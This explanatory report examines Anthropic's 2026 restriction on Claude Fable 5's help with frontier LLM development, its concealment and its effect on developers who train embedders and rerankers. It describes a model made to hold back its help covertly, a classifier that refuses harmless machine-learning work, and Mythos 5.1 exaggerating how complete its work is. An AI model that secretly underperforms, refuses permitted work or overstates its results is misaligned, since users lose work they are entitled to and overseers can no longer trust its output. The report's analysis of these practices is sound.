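# Restrictions on AI help with building frontier models, and where they leave ordinary model training

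## What is being restricted, and why do embedders and rerankers raise the question?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an AI model that would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development". This means work on the most capable large language models, such as the software that trains them across many processors or the design of the chips they run on. In the current text of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it is concerned that Claude might speed up other developers, who could build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it applied the limit. The software developer Jonathon Ready objected to the limit on the day of the release in a blog post, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A day later, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible, as Goldman (2026) reported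 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Ready left Microsoft in 2024 after five years there and now builds Wanderfugl, an AI agent that suggests places to travellers. The app is small and self-funded, but it uses two models that Ready trained. One is an embedder, which turns text or images into lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar items quickly. The other is a reranker, which scores how well each candidate result answers a query and reorders the list. Neither competes with Claude, but developing them involves datasets, training code, graphics processors and test runs, as developing Claude does.

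Ready complained that Anthropic had given a few examples of frontier work without clearly defining it, while ordinary startups now train embedders, build rerankers, and fine-tune and host small language models. Ready's example was CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 for matching images with text. Ready said that models like CLIP were frontier research projects five years ago, and now fine-tunes them for a travel startup.

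The post contained two complaints, and Anthropic's change of course dealt with only one. Ready feared that a developer with a faulty training pipeline could not tell a confused model from a secretly restricted one. A visible notice removes most of that doubt, but it does not tell a developer beforehand which training work is restricted. Few customers were likely to meet the limit, though that is little comfort to a company that trains models every week. In the original system card, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

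### How developers build a large language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The network has layers of simple computing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight. Text enters in short pieces called tokens, and the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by lowering the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the training text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, most leading models use the transformer, a design in which an "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most.

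The work starts with data. For Fable 5, Anthropic combined public web pages collected by its own crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Pretraining, in which the network works through all this material, comes next and usually takes the largest share of the training budget. No single processor could finish in a useful time, so engineers split the job across thousands of chips, which is called distributed training, and write kernels, the small low-level programs that make each chip do its arithmetic fast.

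Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. It turns a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and Anthropic also uses it to bring Claude's behaviour into line with a published statement of values. Throughout training, developers test snapshots of the model for ability and danger. The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model on racks of chips, quickly and cheaply enough for paying users.

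Progress can come from any of these stages. Earlier gains came largely from pretraining bigger models with more data and computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, more of the gains have come from later training and from extra computation when a model is used. So a company that wants to restrict frontier work cannot define it as pretraining alone.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The threshold shifts every few months, and laws and companies set it differently, but the leading systems are easy to recognise. One now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines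 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### What embedders and rerankers do in a search system

A search engine that only matches words fails when the searcher and the document use different ones. For example, a traveller might type "fishing village, not touristy" into an app like Ready's, when the best match in the database describes a quiet harbour that few visitors reach and shares almost no words with the query.

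Before the query arrives, the app's embedder has converted the description of every place into a vector, a list of numbers, and the app has stored the results. TripAlchemy, another small travel app, stores 10,396 experiences as vectors of 384 numbers each, according to *tripalchemy embeddings*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When the traveller presses enter, the same embedder turns the query into a vector q, and the app compares q with each stored vector d. The usual measure is cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls to 0 when they are at right angles. The embedder has been trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so the sleepy harbour is close to the fishing village. The app keeps the closest matches, perhaps 100. Some systems also run a keyword search and pool the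 two lists.

The reranker then processes the query and one candidate together and gives the pair a relevance score between 0 and 1. *Retrieve & Re-Rank*, from the documentation of Sentence Transformers, a software library for such models, describes this step. The app repeats it for all 100 candidates, sorts them by score and shows the traveller the top few. A product with a chat window may instead pass the top documents to an LLM, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

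Search systems use both models because running a reranker on every document would take too long. An embedder processes each document once, in advance, whereas a reranker has to run for every pair of query and document. According to CodeSOTA, a website on machine-learning methods, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych measured the difference in a 2019 paper by searching for the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A model that compares texts pair by pair, as a reranker does, took 65 hours to compare about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). With an embedder, which processed each of the 10,000 sentences once, the whole search took 5 seconds.

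The reranker's extra computation lets it take into account how the words of the query relate to the words of the document. ZeroEntropy's *Bi-Encoders vs Cross-Encoders* gives the example query "companies that did not go bankrupt". An embedder gave the same score, 0.57, to a document about a bankruptcy filing and to one about record profits. A reranker gave them 0.30 and 0.54 respectively. A vendor picked this example, so it illustrates the mechanism and not a typical gain. The traveller who wants somewhere "not touristy" has the same problem with negation.

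Companies of very different sizes build their own embedders and rerankers. Airbnb developed its own embedding-based retrieval to narrow down millions of homes before ranking them. Smaller firms can use guides such as LanceDB's *A report on reranking, training, & fine-tuning rerankers for retrieval* (2025), which covers the choice between a ready-made reranker, a fine-tuned one and one built from scratch. Control over the embedder matters because a replacement produces different vectors, so the company has to recompute all the stored ones. Willison noted this recomputation in October 2026 and said he prefers embedders that users can run themselves if the provider drops them. These examples don't show how many firms train their own search models, but they fit Ready's description of the work as ordinary product engineering.

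A restriction on frontier LLM work could affect search models because many of them are now built from LLMs. Embedders built this way have become dominant, according to *Lychee-Reranker* (2026), a research paper on faster reranking, and many recent rerankers also start from an LLM. The developer takes a pretrained model, called the backbone, and trains it further for search. For instance, *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) replaces the smaller conventional reranker in a document-search system with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, an LLM whose weights Meta lets people download, and leaves every other part the same. An engineer who asked Claude for help with that project would mention an LLM, fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), even though the finished product sorts search results.

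### How a company can limit its model's help

The oldest restrictions are contractual. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Anthropic may ask customers to verify who they are and what they use the service for, and it may suspend those it reasonably believes to be in breach. These terms don't block a prohibited use as it happens, so they rely on deterrence and on Anthropic discovering breaches later.

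A developer can also train the model itself to refuse by fine-tuning it on many unwanted requests, each paired with a refusal, until it declines new requests of the same kind. Because this behavior is stored in the model's weights, the model may need more training if the developer changes which requests count as unwanted.

Safety classifiers are easier to adjust because they are separate systems that check requests or answers and flag those in a restricted category. On Fable models they run on every request, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains, and they cover everything the model takes in, including files, search results and stored memory. A developer can therefore trigger one with a document that someone else wrote. When the classifier for frontier development fires, programs that call Claude directly receive a refusal labelled "frontier_llm".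 Anthropic acknowledges in *Refusals and fallback* that harmless machine-learning work can also set it off, a mistake known as a false positive.

When a request is flagged, the company can refuse it or use fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. In the Claude apps, Fable requests flagged by the frontier-development classifier go to Claude Opus 5 by default, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude have to switch fallback on themselves. Someone in Ready's position would usually still get an answer to a flagged request, but from a weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier and the same fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

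Account checks assess the customer rather than the request. Organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for looser limits through Anthropic's verification programmes, and Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests on the Opus models. It applied a stricter check to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5 at launch. Developers increasingly combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does not undo the protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth in its second update of that year.

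### Four candidate dividing lines

Whatever the tool, someone has to describe the work it should stop. The four main criteria they could use are the amount of compute, the type of model, the purpose of the work or the identity of the user.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Aamir Shakir, who builds embedding and reranking models, suggested in a 2024 interview on the podcast How AI Is Built that eight A100 chips and a couple of days are enough to train a model on the scale of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. At the chips' full rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second each, two days come to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of 10^26. A compute rule would set a threshold somewhere between those two figures.

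A restriction based on model type would depend on whether the finished model writes open-ended text or only scores, sorts and labels. Anthropic already draws a similar line for a related issue, training other models on text that Claude has written. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists semantic search tools as permitted products and general-purpose chatbots as prohibited ones.

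The same code can serve many purposes. A program that spreads a training run over 64 processors might be used to train a chatbot meant to rival Claude, a recommender for an online shop, or models for a university experiment on why models fail. The ban on training "competing" models in Anthropic's commercial terms is a restriction on purpose, because it depends on what the customer intends to do with the result.

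A rule about identity would depend on who is asking, regardless of the code or its purpose. The verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences work partly this way. If model training had such a rule, a travel startup and a rival AI laboratory could get different answers to identically worded requests.

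## Why would an AI company withhold help with building AI, and would that slow anyone?

Where Anthropic should draw the line depends on what it wants the restriction to achieve. If it wanted to prevent dangerous acceleration, it would still help a rival laboratory with excellent safeguards, but if it wanted to protect its business, it would refuse that laboratory first. Anthropic's published reasons are about safety, though critics suspect it is protecting its business. Whatever the motive, the restriction only works if the developers it stops cannot get similar help elsewhere.

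### Anthropic's argument

In February 2026, four months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic argued that by building powerful models, it may help other companies build them sooner. It made this point in Section 6.1 of its *Risk Report* (2026), as a caveat to its risk ratings. The report covers four kinds of catastrophe to which Anthropic's models might contribute, including the production of biological weapons and the sabotage of an organisation by a model working inside it. Anthropic rated all four risks as low or very low.

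Anthropic could keep its own models safe and still make the world more dangerous, because its work can speed up other developers. They can train their models on Claude's answers, learn from leaked secrets, or study Claude to work out how Anthropic improved it. Less directly, Anthropic's sales show investors that AI makes money, and its orders for computing capacity encourage suppliers to build more. A developer who speeds up in any of these ways may end up with a system as risky as Claude "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

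That conclusion also assumes that faster development is more dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't commit to. Faster development gives researchers less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet capable enough to do great harm. It also gives developers less practice with safeguards and governments less time to regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI may also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. And it may arrive before hardware becomes so plentiful that runaway progress could be even faster. Anthropic calls the matter difficult to quantify.

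Some of these reasons depend on who is speeding up. The argument about democracies would support helping a well-run laboratory in a democracy and refusing a state-backed one elsewhere, but a classifier that evaluates only the request treats both the same.

Section 6.1 did not mention direct help, such as Claude writing training software for an engineer at another company. Anthropic extended its reasoning to such help in June. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic gives Section 6.1 as the motive for the new safeguard and says it remains "uncertain about the severity of these risks". In the first version of the card, Anthropic also cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quoted that phrase in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), and Anthropic has since removed it from the passage.

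The card gives a separate reason for using a classifier even though the terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models. A contract alone would restrain only the customers who respect it and give an advantage to those who don't. Anthropic has described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and used some of them to collect Claude's answers for distillation, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

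Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, made the point about direct help explicit. Its section on acceleration now lists other developers' use of Claude in their own AI work, alongside distillation, the spread of Anthropic's research and the company's effect on investment, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low to low.

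### How much do models speed up AI research?

Withholding Claude's help can only slow AI development if Claude is useful for AI research. Anthropic applies two tests before it treats a model as able to automate that research. One is whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so that a year's worth of advances takes six months. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, met neither test, and in September that its successor, Mythos 5.1, met neither.

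The main public evidence on the pace of progress is a trend line. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that puts Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. In its September system card, Anthropic scores Mythos 5 at 159.5, Claude Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0. These scores are above the line that earlier models followed, but by about the same margin as Mythos Preview, from April. If each model were helping to build a much better successor, the margin should grow with every release. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump.

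A steady trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because if research gets harder while AI makes researchers faster, the two effects can cancel out. Anthropic says that using its models internally is a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. It keeps many of its other indicators private and warns that they lag, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

Anthropic built a test called CoBench from problems its engineers had solved, to see whether a model could replace staff. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the root cause of a fault. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. In August, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had removed the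 problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these scores understate how often the models succeed on ordinary faults. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

Measured gains are much larger on short, well-defined tasks. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which models speed up the training of an LLM. The average speed-up was 17 times with Claude Opus 4.5, 34 times with Opus 4.6 and 52 times with Mythos Preview. But in an internal Anthropic survey of 18 people, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

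In everyday work, too, speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. Anthropic's typical engineer produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and AI wrote about 80% of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). Progress may still have less than doubled. If a share p of a project speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If writing code is half the work, coding eight times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, because the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for training runs, would take as long as before.

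Much of the outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models do research and software work. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of this risk as very low.

METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but it also had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level in open-ended research and in a test of conceptual reasoning. On this evidence, models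 already give substantial help with well-defined engineering, but their effect on a whole laboratory's pace is smaller and much harder to measure.

### Why restrict a model that cannot replace researchers?

In the system card that introduced the restriction, Anthropic also assessed the model as "well below the capability level of our human engineers". The two positions are compatible, because a model too weak to automate research can still speed it up enough that a company might restrict its help. A laboratory that works 1.5 times as fast makes 18 months of progress in a year, which is still short of the doubling that Anthropic tests for.

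Anthropic also treats the doubling as an early warning. It worries most that AI-driven research could compound, with an effect like scaling up AI development by a factor of 10^3 to 10^10 within a year, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the August report. In that report, Anthropic judged that the doubling had not happened, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. Its most concrete tests had become too easy for the models, and it had seen early signs of possible acceleration.

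A comparison with Anthropic's staff is also a poor guide to what other teams would gain. A company with no specialist in distributed training might benefit more than Anthropic does, because Claude would supply knowledge it lacks, or it might benefit less, because it is less likely to notice the model's mistakes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often states as fact guesses it could easily have checked, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims.

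Anthropic rates the risk from automated research at its own company as low, although its researchers use its strongest models to build new ones. It argues that similar help would be more dangerous elsewhere because other developers may lack safeguards. That position is coherent, but the classifier works from requests, which don't show what safeguards a customer will build. A careful laboratory and a reckless one therefore get the same answer when they ask for the same pretraining pipeline.

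### Safety or competition?

Because of this mismatch, the rival explanation, that Anthropic is protecting its lead, is hard to dismiss. Lambert, who works on openly available models, argued on release day that the measure looked far more like protection of Anthropic's competitive position than like safety. Lambert's main evidence was that Anthropic openly redirected requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model but concealed what it did to requests about AI research. Lambert asked why no classifier openly downgraded those requests too. Anthropic switched to such a classifier within two days, so this evidence no longer counts for much.

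Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote in a comment that Goldman quoted that the hidden limits lent far more weight to the claim that labs have used AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Ball was describing the policy's effect on the credibility of AI safety, which could suffer even if Anthropic's motives were sincere.

There is better evidence for the commercial explanation than for the concealment. Anthropic has verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity but not for model training, so a rival with strong safeguards cannot earn an exemption. The restricted work is also close to the work that would threaten Anthropic's sales. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, which gave its technical lead an immediate financial value. It built that lead partly on research that other companies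 published, such as Google's work on the transformer.

Other facts fit the commercial explanation less well. In February, Anthropic published its worry about acceleration along with reasons acceleration might be good, which would be odd if it were preparing a pretext. Competitors also still get much of the help, because the fallback is another capable Claude model.

Safety and self-interest often favor the same policies in this industry. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors who copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures increase the risk of misuse. Such copying also costs those four companies money, though the warning may still be correct. Outsiders therefore cannot infer a company's motive from its policy alone.

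Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does not have to choose between the two explanations. Even if the restriction is partly or wholly competitive, Mowshowitz considers that a legitimate reason not to help other companies develop frontier models, and called only the original concealment a serious mistake. This reasonably answers the complaint that Anthropic has no right to refuse, since businesses commonly decline to equip their competitors. But it doesn't show that the refusal makes anyone safer, which is the justification Anthropic offers. Whether it does depends partly on what Anthropic does with the same capability.

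### Should the leading lab restrict itself?

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had "chosen the opposite of the safe path" because it allows itself to use its top model for frontier research but hinders everyone else who tries, so the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows. By his reasoning, the safe path would be for the leading lab to bar itself from using its best model to build the next one, but let others use it. The frontier would then move more slowly, and the rest of the field would have a chance to catch up.

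Anthropic shares this worry, and warned in its February report that automated research under human control "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". A restriction that binds everyone except the leading company makes such a disruption more likely.

By August, Anthropic's researchers appeared to have a better assistant than any competitor could buy from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best available model, and that it was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggested several possible reasons for keeping the model internal, including that it might be specialised for Anthropic's own work or that releasing it might accelerate others.

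Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, objected that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Lambert objected on political grounds, arguing that such a powerful technology will not stay under one private company's control because governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open. In Lambert's view, an open ecosystem would be much safer than government control. But open models bring back the problem in Section 6.1, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Howard and Lambert worry most about the concentration of power, while Anthropic worries most about dangerous systems becoming widely available.

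Anthropic generally answers calls for restraint by arguing that a careful developer who stops alone gives the lead to careless ones. It used this argument in February when it dropped a promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. If a careful developer stopped alone, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also believes that being at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that competitors can adopt and gives it credibility when it advises governments, though it says it would not preserve that position at all costs.

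This answer is a stronger argument against a complete halt than against the policy that Howard's complaint implies. Under that policy, Anthropic could still train new models with weaker assistants, and would lose only the extra speed that its best model provides. That loss and the benefit of restricting rivals both depend on how much Claude speeds up frontier research, which is uncertain. If the speedup is slight, Anthropic would lose little by giving it up, and withholding it from rivals achieves little. If the speedup is large, the restriction on rivals and Anthropic's exemption from it both matter more.

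In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic wrote that if it were possible to slow AI development effectively, "that would likely be a good thing". Proposals for the leading labs to slow down together are meant to make that possible without any lab having to stop alone.

### What a blocked developer can use instead

The restriction slows a developer only to the extent that Fable is better than the next best assistant. Let T be the time a project would take without AI, r_F the speed-up with Fable and r_S the speed-up with the best substitute. The delay is T/r_S − T/r_F. To use invented figures, suppose a 12-month project runs 1.5 times as fast with Fable and 1.4 times as fast with the substitute. It would take about 8.6 months instead of 8, a delay of about 17 days. A good substitute would keep the delay short even if Fable were much more helpful than in this example.

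The nearest substitute is Anthropic's own fallback model, Claude Opus 5. The two models' uncertainty ranges on Anthropic's combined benchmark score overlap almost completely, at 157.4 to 167.1 for Opus 5 and 158.2 to 169.0 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on CoBench, but Anthropic suspects that this result is an artefact of the test, because its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat, but not dramatically, more useful for such work.

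METR's contest to train a small language model is closer to the restricted work than either of those measures, and Mythos 5.1 did considerably better in it than Opus 5. So the restriction probably deprives people who train language models of useful help, even if it makes little difference to general programming. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, so the gap with Opus 5 has probably widened.

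Rival companies sell substitutes too. In June, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time, passed 15.8%. By this measure, a blocked customer would have lost nothing by switching to GPT-5.5, which also did better than the fallback.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were further behind. In June, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index of ten tests, with Opus 4.8 answering some of the questions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that was then the strongest open-weight model, scored 53.9, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7. The tests cover general work, so they are only a rough measure of how well a model can help train other models. But no provider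 can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model that a developer runs on its own machines, so Anthropic can delay such a developer only until open models catch up.

The restriction therefore does little to slow well-funded rivals such as OpenAI and Google, which are the most able to build a system as powerful as Claude. They can use their own leading models for research, and Anthropic's classifier has no effect on those. Developers without a frontier model of their own have more to lose, including small laboratories and academic researchers. Lambert considers their work crucial to keeping the technology safe, and wrote of no longer being able to trust the best available model for it. Some developers with weak safeguards surely lack a frontier model too, and the restriction may slow them, as Anthropic intends.

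Withholding help would have a greater effect if all the leading companies withheld the same help. The Hacker News reports that Google disrupted distillation attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning abilities. But a company can stop customers from harvesting its model's answers and still let the model write their pretraining code, so Google's action doesn't show whether Gemini would help a competitor with that code. OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum, but that doesn't show whether its models would help either.

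## What happened when the first restriction was hidden from users?

Anthropic published two documents about Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and only one mentioned the limit on frontier LLM development. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would discuss each of the model's new safeguards in turn, then described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic said that requests flagged in those areas would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that "users will be informed whenever this occurs".

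The other limit was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, in a passage that Ready highlighted the same day. Fable would give less effective help with requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and machine-learning chip design. Fable would still answer these requests itself, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

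The omission made the launch post misleading. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. Sessions under the hidden limit also involved no fallback, so anyone who had read only the post would have assumed they used the full-strength model.

### How to weaken a model for one request

In the card, Anthropic listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of its methods, so it may have used others. All three can change the model for a single request, so the same model can work at full capability for one customer and at reduced capability for the next.

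Prompt modification is the simplest method. Software between the user and the model rewrites the request or adds instructions to it, and the model answers the altered text. The software might add an instruction to stick to general principles and leave out code. The user sees only the original question and the reply.

A steering vector changes a model's answers without changing its weights. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can find a direction v in those numbers that corresponds to some trait, often by averaging h over texts that show the trait and subtracting the average over texts that don't. If the company then replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, the answers shift towards the trait, or away from it if α is negative.

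Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) also leaves the original weights unchanged, but it trains a small set of extra ones. In the best-known version, LoRA, a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights W becomes W + BA, where B might have only 8 columns and A only 8 rows. Together, B and A then contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. A company could train these extra weights to weaken the model's answers on one subject and load them only for flagged requests. Small firms use the same technique to adapt open-weight models cheaply.

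### How many users would have met it

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in every 10,000. It expected these requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the average is a poor measure of the effect on those customers.

Suppose those organisations made up exactly 0.1% of customers, each sent an average amount of traffic, and together they made all the restricted requests. They would account for 0.1% of traffic, and the limit would have applied to 0.03/0.1, or 30%, of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. Either way, a company that trained language models could have run into the limit every day, even though almost no other customers would ever have encountered it.

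The estimate also didn't separate the requests Anthropic meant to restrict from those it would restrict by mistake. Outsiders couldn't check either number because they couldn't count the requests whose answers Anthropic had weakened.

### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

Anthropic announced the end of the secrecy in a statement on its developer account on X, where it also explained why it had hidden the restriction. It wrote that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

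The argument for secrecy is that notices help users work out what is restricted. A user who gets a notice learns that a particular request was over the line, and one who collects enough notices can work out roughly where the line is. To keep the restriction effective, the company then has to restrict a margin of harmless requests around the work it wants to stop. Without notices, users learn much less about the line, so the company can draw it closer to that work. On this argument, secrecy would have benefited ordinary machine-learning engineers most, because their requests fall in the margin.

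This is a trade-off, and the visible safeguards showed its other side within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" on the Wednesday triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. But the notice revealed the mistake, so it could be publicised. Fable was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

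Anthropic made its limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons visible, though a successful bypass of those could do more immediate harm. If hidden limits are more robust, it had a stronger case for hiding those than the one on frontier development. The most likely explanation for hiding the latter is a lack of time. Anthropic had spent months on the safeguards it described in the launch post, and an external bug bounty had tested its cybersecurity classifiers for more than 1,000 hours. The statement suggests that a visible limit on frontier development was not ready to the same standard, and that Anthropic chose to hide the limit rather than delay the model.

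Secrecy would also have protected the limit less than the argument implies, because Anthropic had announced it. A well-funded rival would have known to look for weakened answers, though it might still have had trouble recognising them without having seen Fable's full-strength work on a pretraining pipeline for comparison. Honest users had the same difficulty and fewer resources to investigate.

### A hard problem or a withheld answer?

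The backlash began within hours. According to Understanding AI, Dean Ball called the policy "shockingly hostile", and Nathan Lambert considered any model "categorically misaligned" if it became less capable without the user being told. A misaligned model is one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. AI safety researchers worry in particular about models that pretend to do their best, and in this case the company had arranged for its own model to hold back.

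The practical complaint was that a bad answer had become ambiguous. Even a very good assistant sometimes fails on a difficult bug. How much the hidden limit should have worried someone who got a bad answer depends on how often the limit applied to that person's work, and some invented figures show by how much. Suppose Fable gives a poor answer to 10% of hard questions at full strength and to 60% when restricted. For a user whose requests are restricted 0.03% of the time, the probability that a poor answer came from the restriction is

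(0.0003 × 0.6) / (0.0003 × 0.6 + 0.9997 × 0.1) ≈ 0.2%.

For an engineer at a company where Anthropic restricts 30% of requests, it is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%.

Most customers could therefore have ignored the policy, while a laboratory that built pretraining pipelines should have assumed it was affected. Engineers who train small models for search, as Ready does, were in the most awkward position because they could not tell which group they were in. The secrecy made Anthropic's vague definition a bigger problem, since an engineer could not find out what was restricted even by triggering the restriction.

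Goldman reports that developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. With a hidden limit in place, any later drop in quality would have raised the same suspicion, whether or not the limit contributed to it.

### Mistakes that nobody could report

A user who sees a notice on a harmless request can complain, and companies use such complaints to correct their classifiers. With the restriction hidden, an engineer whose reranker code triggered it by mistake would have received a mediocre answer and blamed the model, the code or the question. Anthropic could also have widened the restriction later without outsiders noticing.

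Anthropic could still have found some errors. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, so its staff could have reviewed a sample of restricted requests. But a reviewer can't always tell from a request what the customer is building, and hiding the restriction kept customers, who do know, from helping to find errors.

Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because much of their work resembles frontier development. Some pretrain small models to study how bad behaviour arises, and others fine-tune models or examine their internal workings. Nick Cammarata, who studies the inside of neural networks, was among those who could not tell whether the limit covered their research, and several became reluctant to use Fable at all. Anthropic said the limit would not affect the vast majority of coding work, which may well have been true. But researchers who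 could not check whether it affected their own work had to avoid the model or use it without knowing, so the policy could deter safety work that the classifier would never have flagged.

### What happens to independent testing

Understanding AI reported that critics also worried academic researchers would be unable to benchmark the model. A hidden limit makes test failures hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 test questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score is 54%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90%, and a tester who sees the refusals can report both figures. If the model instead answers all 100 questions and a hidden limit spoils some of the answers, the tester gets a single score and cannot tell how much the limit lowered it.

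Evaluators later needed this distinction for Fable's visible limits. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable refused many medical questions that earlier Claude models had answered. On two older text benchmarks, GPT-5 had higher raw scores, but Fable was more accurate on the questions it answered. On a harder test that combines medical images and text, Fable reached 80.2%, against 62.3% and 55.0% for two earlier Claude models. The refused questions may have been harder than the rest, so accuracy on answered questions can overstate a model's ability, and readers can allow for this only because the refusals were visible.

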